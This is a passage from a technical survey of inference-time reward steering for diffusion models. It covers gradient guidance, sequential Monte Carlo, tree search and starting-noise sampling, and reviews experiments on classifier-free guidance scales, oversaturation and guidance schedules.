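As Uehara and colleagues explain, $p_r$ is the distribution that maximizes the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, so the temperature is the price of moving away from the model. The example shows the trade-off at $\tau=0.5$:

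| Distribution | Share with reward 1 | KL divergence from the model | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10% | 0 | 0.100 |
| Best of four samples | 34% | 0.22 | 0.235 |
| Reward-tilted | 45% | 0.41 | 0.247 |
| Only images with reward 1 | 100% | 2.30 | −0.151 |

The second row is best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the best of $N$ finished images. The chance that at least one of four images is good is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the rewards, so if the good images had reward 10 instead of 1, the best of four would still be good 34% of the time, while the tilted distribution would consist almost entirely of good images. Importance sampling instead picks one of the $N$ images at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, and the distribution of the picked image approaches the tilted distribution as $N$ grows.

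### The exact guidance term

Both of these methods waste effort on images that turn out badly. To steer during sampling, one needs the score of the target at every noise level. Adding noise to $p_r$ gives the density

$$p_r(x_t)=\frac1Z\int p(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\tau}\,p(x_t|x_0)\,dx_0$$

Bayes' rule, applied as in the derivation of CFG's missing term, moves $p(x_t)$ out of the integral and leaves an average over the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

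$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_r(x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\tau}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

The model supplies the first term on the right, and the second is the exact guidance term. A sampler that added this guidance term at every step would draw from $p_r$, given exact scores and small steps. Classifier guidance is the special case where the reward is a log-probability and $\tau=1$. For CFG's tilted density, the conditional and unconditional predictions provide all of the exact guidance term except the Rényi term, which CFG leaves out.

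Reinforcement learning has a name for the quantity inside the gradient. The soft value function is

$$V_t(x_t)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\tau}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

and the exact guidance term is its gradient divided by $\tau$. It acts as a forecast of the final reward that gives extra weight to good outcomes. In the example, the forecast at the start of sampling is 0.247, although the average reward is only 0.1. The forecasts at neighbouring steps are linked, because $e^{V_t/\tau}$ is the average of $e^{V_{t-1}/\tau}$ over the possible next steps.

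The average in the value function takes too much computation to estimate directly. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) notes that drawing one clean image from $p(x_0|x_t)$ requires running all the remaining denoising steps. With 50 steps and 100 such runs at each, a single guided image would need about 120,000 passes through the network, and the sampler would still have to compute a gradient through them. A hundred runs would also be too few if high-reward images were rare, since those images dominate the average. All practical methods therefore replace the value function with something that takes less computation, or correct for not having it.

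### Gradient guidance on the predicted image

The cheapest substitute uses the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$, which the sampler already computes at every step. Instead of averaging over many possible images, the method scores this one estimate and treats $r(\hat x_0(x_t))$ as the value. Chung and colleagues introduced this as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) for problems such as filling in missing parts of a photograph, where the reward measures agreement with the known pixels. Universal guidance, from Bansal and colleagues, does the same with ready-made classifiers. Each denoising step runs as follows:

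1. Run the diffusion network on $x_t$ and compute $\hat x_0$.
2. Score $\hat x_0$ with the reward model.
3. Find the gradient of the score with respect to $x_t$ by backpropagation, which works backwards through the reward model and the diffusion network.
4. Take the usual random step, with its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2/\tau$ times this gradient.

The shift in the last line comes from approximating the value function as linear over the width of one step. Uehara and colleagues show that the error from this approximation disappears as the steps get smaller. The error from scoring $\hat x_0$ remains however small the steps are.

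Suppose the model produces only two "images", $x=-1$ and $x=+1$, equally often, and the reward is $r(x)=x^2$. Both images have reward 1, but the point halfway between them, $x=0$, has reward 0. At high noise both images are still equally likely, so the predicted mean is 0 and the method forecasts a reward of 0. The correct forecast is 1, because both images have reward 1.

The gradient is also wrong, because both outcomes have the same reward and the exact guidance term is therefore zero everywhere. But if $x_t$ is slightly closer to $+1$, the gradient of $\hat x_0^2$ pushes it further that way. When the two images are equally common, the errors on the two sides balance. If the model produced $+1$ four times as often as $-1$, the predicted mean at high noise would be about 0.6, and the method would push almost every sample towards $+1$, making the rarer image rarer still although its reward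 is just as high. If the reward were reversed so that only $x=0$ scored well, the method would pull samples towards a point where the model has no images.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) splits the error into two parts. Replacing the soft value with the average reward never makes the forecast too high, and in the 10% example this alone lowers it from 0.247 to 0.1. Replacing the average reward with the reward of the average image can make the forecast too high or too low, and it causes the whole error in the two-point example. Jain and colleagues also plotted the one-step predictions of a diffusion model trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. The predictions were accurate near the end of sampling but essentially random at the highest noise levels. *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes another source of error, which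 is that the predicted mean is computed from a learned score instead of the true one.

The shortcut gives the right gradient when the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear. The spread of possible clean images is then the same for every $x_t$, so the forecast is off by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. Photographs are far from Gaussian, and aesthetic scores are far from linear.

The method needs a differentiable reward, and backpropagation through the diffusion network takes time and memory. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), the method raised the sampling time from 2.4 to 20 seconds. A developer can avoid both the plug-in error and backpropagation through the diffusion network by training a separate network to predict $\mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_0)/\tau}|x_t]$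 from noisy images, as with classifier guidance, but this requires new training for every reward.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Instead of a better forecast, one can use a poor forecast and correct it later. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) denoises $K$ samples side by side, which papers call particles. At each step, the algorithm does three things:

1. It moves every particle one denoising step, using some proposal $q(x_{t-1}|x_t)$, either the plain model or the model with gradient guidance.
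2. It gives every particle a weight.
3. It draws $K$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, so that promising particles get copies and others disappear.

In the twisted diffusion sampler of Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, the weight is, in the notation used here,

$$w=\frac{p(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}|x_t)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1}))-r(\hat x_0(x_t))}{\tau}\right)$$

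The fraction corrects for a proposal that differs from the model. The exponential gives more weight to a particle whose forecast has just improved. If the plain model moves four particles and their forecasts rise from 0 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, they receive on average 0.6, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.8 copies at $\tau=0.5$. At $\tau=0.1$, the third particle would receive on average 93% of the copies.

Bad forecasts do less harm here because the intermediate forecasts cancel when the weights along a path are multiplied together, including an initial weight for the starting noise. The product is $\exp(r(x_0)/\tau)$ for the finished image. In the two-point example, an undecided particle gets a forecast of 0 where it should have 1. If it survives long enough to settle on $-1$ or $+1$, its weights as it settles multiply to $e^2$, which corrects for the low forecast. Wu and colleagues prove that the particles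 converge to the exact conditional distribution as $K$ goes to infinity, even with inaccurate forecasts, provided the proposals and weights satisfy some regularity conditions.

The twisted sampler uses gradients in its proposal, so its standard form needs a differentiable, strictly positive likelihood. Feynman-Kac steering, from Singhal and colleagues, drops this requirement. Its proposal can be the plain model, and its weights, called potentials, can be any functions whose product along the path equals $\exp(r(x_0)/\tau)$. Importance sampling is the special case in which every potential before the last step is 1.

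Singhal and colleagues compare several potentials. The difference potential is the exponential in the formula above. When the reward has a maximum, this potential puts particles that reach it early at a disadvantage, because they can't improve further and resampling favours those that still can. The max potential uses the highest forecast so far and divides out the surplus at the end. In their tests it gave better prompt fidelity but less variety among the particles. They also resample only every 20 steps out of 100, since neighbouring steps hardly differ. This saves computation and gives the particles time to spread out.

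Copies of a particle are useful only if they later diverge, so the sampler must add fresh noise as it runs. With deterministic DDIM, two copies would end as the same image. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow-matching models, using either their deterministic steps or the steps of a random process, but copies diverge only with the random steps.

Reweighting can also correct CFG. The output density of deterministic CFG differs from the tilted density by the exponential factor in Jiang and Ma's formula. The sampler already computes the two scores in that factor, so it can accumulate the factor and weight each image by its inverse. In the Gaussian case at $w=3$, this restores the tilted variance of 0.5. But the CFG samples are narrower than the target, and in this case the weights have infinite variance, so the correction would be unreliable with only a few images.

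The general problem with SMC is weak overlap between the proposal and the target. Wu and colleagues cite a result that importance sampling needs a number of particles exponential in the KL divergence between the two. Resampling along the way helps, but Uehara and colleagues warn that at low temperatures the particles tend to collapse into copies of one image. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how close the particles are to this collapse. For the four particles above, it is 3.4 at $\tau=0.5$ and 1.2 at $\tau=0.1$. Singhal and colleagues ran their image experiments at a temperature equivalent to 0.1 with a reward that ranges from −2 to 2, so an image that scores half a point higher gets about 150 times the weight. They also report the best particle of each run, which raises the reward but means the reported images are no longer samples from the tilted distribution.

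### Learning a better proposal

Standard SMC moves particles with the plain model and applies the reward afterwards. If high-reward images are rare, most particles have already moved toward low-reward ones by the time the weights are computed. A twisting function $\psi_t(x_t)$ changes the proposal to favor next steps with high $\psi$. The best choice is $\psi_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[e^{r(x_0)/\tau}|x_t]$, the same intractable average as before. With it, all weights are equal and a single particle is an exact sample.

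Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn an approximation to this function in stages. Fitting it directly to the target is unstable, because at first almost no paths reach the target and a few of them carry all the weight. At each stage, the algorithm generates a batch of paths with the current twist and finds the distribution closest to the target within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, the trust region. The closed-form solution is to raise each path's weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a path that had 100 times the weight of another gets only 10 times. The algorithm then fits the next twist to the reweighted paths by maximum likelihood.

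Wang and colleagues prove that these updates follow a path towards the target and reduce the variance of the remaining weights. The diffusion model's parameters stay fixed and the reward can be a black box. However, the twist has to be learned, so the method still needs some of the training that steering was meant to avoid.

### Value-based selection and tree search

SVDD, proposed by Xiner Li and colleagues, steers each image separately. From the current $x_t$ it generates $M$ candidates for the next step, computes a reward forecast $V$ for each, and keeps one with probability proportional to $\exp(V/\tau)$. At temperature $\tau = 0$ it always keeps the candidate with the highest forecast, which amounts to a beam search. SVDD needs no gradient, and copies of one image can't crowd out the others. For this reason Uehara and colleagues prefer SVDD to SMC when the goal is a high reward and the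 temperature is low.

But forecast errors no longer cancel in SVDD, because it compares only candidates from the same parent and no later weight corrects an earlier mistake. If the forecasts are exact, the method approaches $p_r$ as $M$ grows, but with forecasts based on $\hat x_0$ it converges to the wrong distribution however many candidates it uses. Uehara and colleagues also describe a hybrid that selects among candidates for each particle and then resamples across particles.

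Diffusion Tree Sampling, from Jain and colleagues, replaces the forecasts with rewards from finished images and reuses them. It builds a tree in which each node is a noisy image and each branch is a possible denoising step. One iteration has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down, choosing among the existing branches with probability proportional to $\exp(V/\tau)$.
2. **Expansion.** At a node that may still grow, add a new branch by taking a random step with the model. Nodes with more visits may have more branches.
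3. **Rollout.** Continue denoising from there to a finished image, and keep the whole path in the tree.
4. **Backup.** Score the image and update the value of every node on the path from the values of its children.

If a node has led to one image with reward 1 and one with reward 0, its value at $\tau=0.5$ is $0.5\log\frac{e^2+1}{2}$, about 0.72. Another image with reward 0 from a new branch lowers it to 0.57. In the two-point example, a single rollout from the undecided state gives the correct value of 1. Rollouts thus carry information from the end of sampling, where the reward is reliable, back to the noisy steps where $\hat x_0$ is useless.

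For a bounded reward, Jain and colleagues prove that the samples converge to $p_r$ as the number of iterations goes to infinity. A search variant always takes the most promising branch, after adding a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and returns one high-scoring image. A node's value averages over everything found beneath it, so a single very high score in an unlikely region has little effect, which may limit overoptimization.

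Tree search is harder to run in parallel than SMC because its iterations depend on one another, although an implementation can batch the network calls at the same noise level. Once the tree is built, drawing samples from it takes almost no compute, but samples repeat when they far outnumber the finished images in the tree. Each prompt needs its own tree.

### Choosing the starting noise

In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise $x_T$ determines the finished image $F(x_T)$, so steering can happen entirely before the first step. Drawing the noise from a density proportional to $p(x_T)\exp(r(F(x_T))/\tau)$ and then sampling as usual produces exactly $p_r$. Best-of-N is the crudest way to search for high-reward noise.

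The starting noise also matters for SMC, because better weighting at later steps can't make up for a good region that no particle ever entered. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) analyzes a reward that only a small share $\varepsilon$ of starting noises can satisfy, judged by their predicted images. It shows that if the reward gap is large enough, the KL divergence between ordinary noise and the ideal starting noise is at least of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of particles needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so SMC needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is about a thousand, roughly the number of random draws it takes to find one good noise.

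Yoon and colleagues' Ψ-Sampler uses a Markov chain to find initial noise that is likely to lead to a high reward. Each proposal mixes the current noise with fresh noise and a step along the gradient of $r(\hat x_0(x_T))$, and an acceptance test keeps the chain sampling from its target distribution. The mixing proportions keep the result close to ordinary Gaussian noise, which the network was trained to denoise. SMC then starts from the noise samples the chain has found.

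Oh and colleagues find that such a chain can get stuck. If the prompt asks for four objects in four given boxes, the chain may settle on noise that places only two correctly, because every small change lowers the reward and a large change is almost always rejected. Their method, PATHS, runs several chains at increasing temperatures, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the original. The reward has less influence on the hotter chains, so they explore more freely. Every few steps, the algorithm proposes swapping the states of neighbouring chains. If the hotter chain has the higher reward, the swap is always accepted. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it falls as the gap in reward grows. With temperatures of 0.5 and 1, a proposed swap that would move a state with a reward 0.4 lower into the colder chain is accepted 67% of the time.

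These chains score $\hat x_0$ at the highest noise level, where the estimate is least reliable. A later SMC stage can correct for this in the limit of many particles. Oh and colleagues note that the estimate is better in models distilled to a few steps. These models also leave fewer later steps in which to steer.

### From limits to finite samples

The methods differ in what they require and in the limit, if any, that makes them exact:

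| Method | Differentiable reward? | Main cost | Samples $p_r$ in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | $N$ full runs | No, tends to the highest-scoring image |
| Gradient guidance on $\hat x_0$ | Yes | Backpropagation at every step | No |
| Twisted diffusion sampler | Yes | $K$ runs with backpropagation | Yes, with many particles |
| Feynman-Kac steering | No | $K$ runs plus scoring | Yes, with many particles |
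| Trust-region twisting | No | Learning the twist, then $K$ runs | Yes, with many particles |
| SVDD | No | $M$ candidates per step | Only with exact values and many candidates |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | No | One tree per prompt | Yes, with many iterations |
| Ψ-Sampler or PATHS, then SMC | Yes | Chain steps with gradients, then $K$ runs | Yes, with long chains and many particles |

A limit says nothing about how good four particles are. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, bound the error for a finite amount of data. Their sampler learns the value function by regression from $N$ pairs of noisy and finished images. If the learned values have a typical error of at most $\varepsilon_v$ and the rewards span a range $R$, then for the ordinary reward-tilted target

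$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{e^{R/\tau}}{2\tau}\,\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images, and $T$ is the number of denoising steps. The required $N$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon_v^2$.

With $R=1$, $\tau=0.5$ and 50 steps, the bound is about $52\,\varepsilon_v$, so guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 requires a value error below 0.002. At $\tau=0.1$ the factor is almost 780,000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice, and people usually run these methods at low temperatures. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

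The proof also assumes that the regression can represent the true value function and that the sampler draws exactly from each tilted step. Real samplers approximate those draws with a few candidates or particles, and Liang and Yu leave the analysis of that error to future work. They mention that Zhu and Lu (2026) separately analyze how errors in the value function affect the number of particles that SMC needs.

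They mainly study a different target, which penalizes the tail of the distribution because a high average reward can hide a few very bad images. They define cost as negative reward, modify it above a threshold, and find the best threshold with a one-dimensional search. SVDD and SMC then work as before with the modified cost. In the strictest version, focused on the worst 20% of images, all images with costs below the threshold count the same, and each unit of cost above it counts five times.

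## Experiments on strong guidance, lost diversity and oversaturated images

The guidance scale $w$ is the simplest steering control covered so far, since it needs no reward model and no extra samples. The proofs do not establish how much $w$ distorts the output of a trained network. The most direct test is to vary $w$ while keeping the model and prompts fixed.

### What happens when only the scale changes

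Unguided images ($w=1$) are often poor. Li and colleagues found that those made from the same starting noise look alike even when the class labels differ. The FID between two classes was also lower for unguided images than for real photographs, and CFG raised it. Moderate guidance therefore restores features that the plain conditional model leaves vague.

Ho and Salimans ran the original sweep in 2022, with 50,000 ImageNet images at each of 41 scales from $w=1$ to $w=5$. Besides FID they measured the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognizes each image with confidence and the whole set covers many classes. Above the low scales that gave the best FID, the Inception Score kept rising while FID got worse. Random samples looked better individually but varied less. Later ImageNet models behaved similarly. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion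 Transformers* (2024) reports its lowest FID, 3.21, at about $w=1.3$, and *Simple diffusion* (2023) found that even small amounts of guidance raised the Inception Score but worsened FID.

Text-to-image users work at much higher scales. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, generated images for 5,000 captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 10 denoising steps. Their results for ordinary CFG include ImageReward, a scoring model trained on human preferences:

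| | $w=3$ | $w=5$ | $w=7$ | $w=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (higher is better) | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.553 | 0.223 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.319 | 0.313 |
| FID (lower is better) | 28.3 | 29.3 | 32.9 | 39.0 |
| Colour saturation | 0.283 | 0.408 | 0.513 | 0.574 |

The match with the prompt peaked at $w=5$ and then fell slightly, while saturation doubled over the range. Using only ten steps exaggerates the damage. At $w=9$, increasing the steps to 20 lowered FID from 39.0 to 29.1 and raised ImageReward from 0.223 to 0.820, but saturation fell only to 0.476. *SAGE* (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts text-to-image model on 10,000 prompts with 50 steps, and the baseline's FID still rose by 31.5 between $w=1$ and $w=10$. The paper's proposed method, which changes how the model is trained, reduced the rise to 23.9.

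### Early guidance, late guidance and two kinds of variety

The images in a set may all show the same composition, or they may differ in composition but share the same fine detail. Jin and colleagues' theory links the first loss of variety to guidance at the start of sampling and the second to guidance at the end.

One experiment tested the effect of early guidance by comparing a constant $w=9$ with schedules that switched from 3 to 9, or from 9 to 3, after the first 10 of 50 steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", constant strong guidance and strong early guidance both gave mostly the same room, with large windows and cool colours. Weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colours. With a prompt for a parked bike, strong early guidance turned nearly every bicycle side-on. The evidence consists of pictures for a few prompts, and the exact set-up is a little uncertain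 because the appendix seems to swap the definitions of the two schedules. Strong guidance also contributes to the copying of training images, which was studied in separate experiments.

To test late guidance, Jin and colleagues started several runs from the same noise and added a small random disturbance to each after a fifth of the steps. The finished images differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103 with a constant $w=3$, but by only 0.0025 with a schedule that ended at $w=5$, where the flying cars in the scene were almost identical across images. Both schedules average 3 over the run, but the second also drops to $w=1$ in the middle, so the difference may not come from the late strength alone. The comparison also covers only one prompt.

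### Where the saturation comes from

The CFG formula looks the same when written for clean-image estimates instead of noise predictions. With $\hat x_c$ for the conditional estimate and $\hat x_u$ for the unconditional one, the guided estimate is

$$\hat x = \hat x_c + (w-1)\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\hat x_c-\hat x_u$$

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, split $\Delta$ into a part parallel to $\hat x_c$ and a part at right angles to it:

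$$\Delta_\parallel=\frac{\langle\Delta,\hat x_c\rangle}{\langle\hat x_c,\hat x_c\rangle}\,\hat x_c,\qquad \Delta_\perp=\Delta-\Delta_\parallel$$

For example, an image with two values might have a conditional estimate of (1, 0) and an unconditional estimate of (0.8, −0.1). Then $\Delta$ is (0.2, 0.1), its part parallel to the conditional estimate is (0.2, 0), and its orthogonal part is (0, 0.1). At $w=7.5$ the multiplier is 6.5, and the guided estimate is (2.3, 0.65). Without the parallel part it is (1, 0.65).

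The parallel part has multiplied the original estimate by 2.3. On the pixel scale mid-grey is 0, so multiplying an image by a number above 1 pushes light areas towards white, dark areas towards black and mild colours towards pure ones. The orthogonal part changes the image's content instead of its contrast. When Sadat and colleagues guided images with only one of the two parts, the parallel part added saturation and hardly improved quality, while the orthogonal part improved quality without oversaturating. The argument depends on the parallel part pointing in the same direction as $\hat x_c$ and, for latent models, on latents behaving roughly like images.

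### Changing the direction of the push

Adaptive projected guidance (APG), the method of Sadat and colleagues, makes three changes to $\Delta$ before multiplying it by $w-1$:

1. It multiplies the parallel part by a factor $\eta\le1$, often close to zero.
2. It shortens $\Delta$ to a fixed maximum length $r$ whenever it is longer. This limits how far one step can drift.
3. It adds a negative multiple of the accumulated earlier updates, a "reverse momentum" that pushes away from directions the sampler has already followed.

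The extra arithmetic takes about 0.45 milliseconds per step on Stable Diffusion XL, against 130 milliseconds for a pass through the network. The projection has to act on the clean-image estimate, because projecting the noise prediction gave almost the same images as plain CFG. Sadat and colleagues measured saturation as the average of the saturation channel over all pixels:

| Model | FID, CFG → APG | Recall, CFG → APG | Saturation, CFG → APG |
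|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, $w=4$ | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, $w=4$ | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, $w=10$ | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, $w=15$ | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

In the paper's ablation on EDM2-S, an ImageNet model, removing the projection raised saturation only from 0.33 to 0.37, still well below the 0.46 of plain CFG. Removing the length limit raised FID the most, from 6.49 to 7.93. The parallel part of the update therefore causes some of the saturation, but the size of the update matters too.

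An independent test of APG by Jin and colleagues was less favourable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 at $w=9$ with 10 steps, saturation was 0.576 with APG and 0.574 with plain CFG, and with 20 steps the two were again almost equal. But ImageReward improved from 0.223 to 0.434. APG has several settings, and those that work for one model may not suit another.

CFG Rescale, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, multiplies the guided prediction by a single number so that its standard deviation matches the conditional prediction's. In the toy example, the standard deviation falls from 0.825 to 0.5, and the estimate (2.3, 0.65) becomes (1.39, 0.39). This reduces the excess contrast but shrinks the useful orthogonal change by the same proportion. Sadat and colleagues found it much less effective than APG on Stable Diffusion XL, though they compared the two only by eye. An older remedy, dynamic thresholding,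 assumes pixel values between −1 and 1, so it doesn't carry over directly to latents. Sadat and colleagues also report that it tends to remove detail.

Karras and colleagues (2024) replace the unconditional prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, giving $\hat x_{\text{weak}}+w(\hat x_{\text{strong}}-\hat x_{\text{weak}})$. Both networks see the same condition, so guidance pushes away from the weak model's errors rather than from other classes. Pavasovic and colleagues report that this gives control over quality without reducing variation, though the method requires training or keeping the weaker model. CFG++, from Chung and colleagues, constrains the update to stay near the set of realistic images.

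*Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) applies guidance separately to different frequencies of the prediction. Adding APG's projection to this method gave more realistic colours. On DiT-XL/2, combining the method with CADS, which adds Gaussian noise to the condition's embedding to make images more varied, outperformed either method alone.

### Changing the strength over time

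The experiments on early and late guidance suggest using the most guidance in the middle. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024) keep $w$ high only between two noise levels and set it to 1 elsewhere, which also saves the unconditional pass outside the interval. The powered-cosine schedule of Xi Wang and colleagues (2024) raises the extra guidance smoothly, from nothing at the start to full strength at the end. With $t$ falling from $T$ to 0, it replaces $w-1$ by

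$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(\pi(1-t/T)^s\big)\Big)(w-1)$$

where $s$ controls how late the rise comes.

Pavasovic and colleagues propose a strength that depends on the size of the gap between the two scores instead of on the time:

$$\tilde s = s_c+(w-1)\,(s_c-s_u)\,\|s_c-s_u\|^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary CFG. With $\alpha=0.1$, a gap of size 100 gets 0.63 times the usual push and a gap of size 0.01 gets 1.58 times. The rule damps the largest updates, and the push still goes to zero when the two scores agree. Pavasovic and colleagues tested it against the other schedules on two ImageNet models and on text-to-image models:

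| Method | DiT-XL/2: FID, recall | EDM2-S: FID, recall | Text-to-image on COCO: FID, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFG | 2.24, 0.575 | 2.23, 0.582 | 5.2, 0.594 |
| Powered cosine | 2.14, 0.599 | 1.95, 0.591 | 5.0, 0.606 |
| Power law | 2.09, 0.596 | 1.86, 0.600 | 4.9, 0.613 |
| Limited interval | 1.97, 0.602 | 1.69, 0.598 | 5.0, 0.608 |
| Power law in an interval | 2.00, 0.614 | 1.67, 0.612 | 5.0, 0.615 |

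The limited interval has three settings, and searching over them can take a lot of compute. For the last row, Pavasovic and colleagues chose the interval from a few warm-up runs instead. The gains are clear on ImageNet but small on text prompts. On one of two models trained on captioned web images, the interval left FID almost unchanged and lowered recall from 0.562 to 0.553. On the other, guidance at every step did better than any interval.

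Jin and colleagues use a triangular schedule. At a nominal scale of 9, $w$ climbs from 1 to 17 halfway through and returns to 1, and a constant factor then brings the average back to 9. Their interval version also has an average of 9, so both apply very strong guidance for part of the run. With 10 steps the results at this scale were:

| Method at $w=9$ | ImageReward | FID | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
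| Ordinary CFG | 0.223 | 39.0 | 0.574 |
| APG | 0.434 | 35.0 | 0.576 |
| Limited interval | 0.723 | 28.4 | 0.193 |
| Triangular schedule | 0.932 | 30.3 | 0.298 |
| Triangular schedule with APG | 0.941 | 29.8 | 0.288 |

These improvements look large because plain CFG performs so badly at $w=9$. At $w=3$, plain CFG already had an ImageReward of 0.894 and an FID of 28.3, while the triangular schedule's best values at any scale were 0.950 and 27.7. In this test, the schedule mostly reduced the harm from a high scale, and a user could have gotten much of that benefit by lowering $w$.

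Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, make the strength depend on where the sample is. Let $\rho$ be the density of the distribution to avoid divided by the density of the one to follow, both at the current noisy image. The extra guidance, which takes the place of $w-1$, is

$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha\rho}{(1+\alpha)-\alpha\rho}$$

For $\alpha=1$, the strength is 0.05 for an image that is ten times as probable under the wanted distribution as under the unwanted one, 1 for an image equally probable under both, and 9 at $\rho=1.8$. In two-dimensional tests, a constant strength either left samples near the unwanted clusters or pushed them into regions with almost no data. The varying strength avoided the unwanted clusters and still covered the wanted ones. Liao and colleagues also report a better trade-off between fidelity and diversity on ImageNet. The method needs an estimate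 of $\rho$, either from an extra classifier trained on noisy images or from a running calculation during sampling.

### Errors that come from the solver

Samplers make errors because they take a finite number of steps, and strong guidance magnifies these errors. *DPM-Solver++* (2022) showed this for high-order solvers, which use additional information about the path to take longer steps. At a guidance scale of 8 with 15 network evaluations, these solvers produced worse images than DDIM, and image quality fell as the order increased.

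*Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) argues that DDIM has the problem too. The analysis uses Gaussian data and considers directions in which images in general vary but images of the class do not. Near the end of sampling, when a step multiplies the noise level by $r$, the exact guided path multiplies a deviation along such a direction by $r^w$. DDIM holds the prediction constant during the step and multiplies the deviation by $1-w(1-r)$. Without guidance, both factors equal $r$. At $w=7.5$ and $r=0.5$, the exact factor is about 0.006 but DDIM's is −2.75, so the deviation changes sign and nearly triples.

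To prevent the change of sign, each step may lower the noise by at most a fraction $1/w$, about 13% here. Over a typical range of noise levels that takes 74 steps, far more than unguided DDIM needs. Zhang's repair changes one coefficient. In the form where noising only adds noise, the step becomes

$$x_{\text{next}}=\hat x_c+r\,(x-\hat x_c)+(r^w-r)(\hat x_u-\hat x_c)$$

where ordinary CFG has $(w-1)(r-1)$ in place of $r^w-r$. In a single jump to zero noise, the toy example from above ends at (2.3, 0.65) with CFG and at (1, 0) with the repaired step.

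On CIFAR-10 at $w=9$ with 8 steps and 50,000 images, the repair lowered FID from 27.9 to 20.9. A classifier recognized the intended class in 94.8% of images, compared with 95.1% for CFG. But KID, another distance between generated and real images in the same feature space, worsened from 0.0108 to 0.0177. On 256 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance setting of 12, the repair nearly eliminated saturated pixels and lowered the CLIP score only from 0.320 to 0.314. Zhang also found that the repaired sampler's images were no closer than ordinary CFG's to the results of a 512-step CFG run, so the repair stabilizes sampling at high scales but does not follow the guided path more accurately.

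The results of Jin and colleagues are consistent with the solver causing only part of the oversaturation. More steps reduced saturation at $w=9$, but with 20 steps it was still far above its value at $w=3$. Zhang's analysis also predicts the noise level below which guidance should be off when it is limited to an interval. It doesn't explain why guidance should also be off at high noise, where the loss of variety found by Jin and colleagues is a more likely reason.

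### What the scores miss, and why people still use high scales

FID combines quality and variety in one number and detects oversaturation poorly. On Stable Diffusion XL, APG reduced saturation by about a third while FID improved by less than 4%. FID also depends on the number of images, so values from different papers are hard to compare. In Zhang's test, the same CFG sampler scored 32.4 with 5,000 images and 27.9 with 50,000.

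A more serious gap is that the experiments did not measure variety within a prompt. Jin and colleagues generated one image per caption, so no score in their tables, including FID, could show whether ten images of a clean bathroom would all depict the same room. ImageReward and the CLIP score are also computed one image at a time, so they cannot measure variety. The ranking of methods can also depend on the metric. At $w=9$, the limited interval had the best FID, but the triangular schedule had the better ImageReward.

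Sadat and colleagues say that people keep using high guidance scales because, despite the strong colours, the images are better than those from the alternatives. Text-to-image models generally need strong guidance to follow a prompt well, and a user notices a missing object sooner than a slightly unnatural sky. The lost variety is also hard to notice, because someone who wants one picture seldom sees the others the model could have made.

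## Experiments with reward guidance and search in image, video and audio

A user who wants one good image can leave the guidance scale unchanged and use more computation instead, generating many images and keeping the one a scoring model rates highest (best-of-N). Steering methods with guarantees in the limit of many particles are meant to use that computation better, but users can usually run only a few particles. Experiments therefore need to compare these methods with both best-of-N at the same amount of computation and a model fine-tuned on human preferences, which needs extra training but no more computation per image than the original model.

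### What a plain search gains

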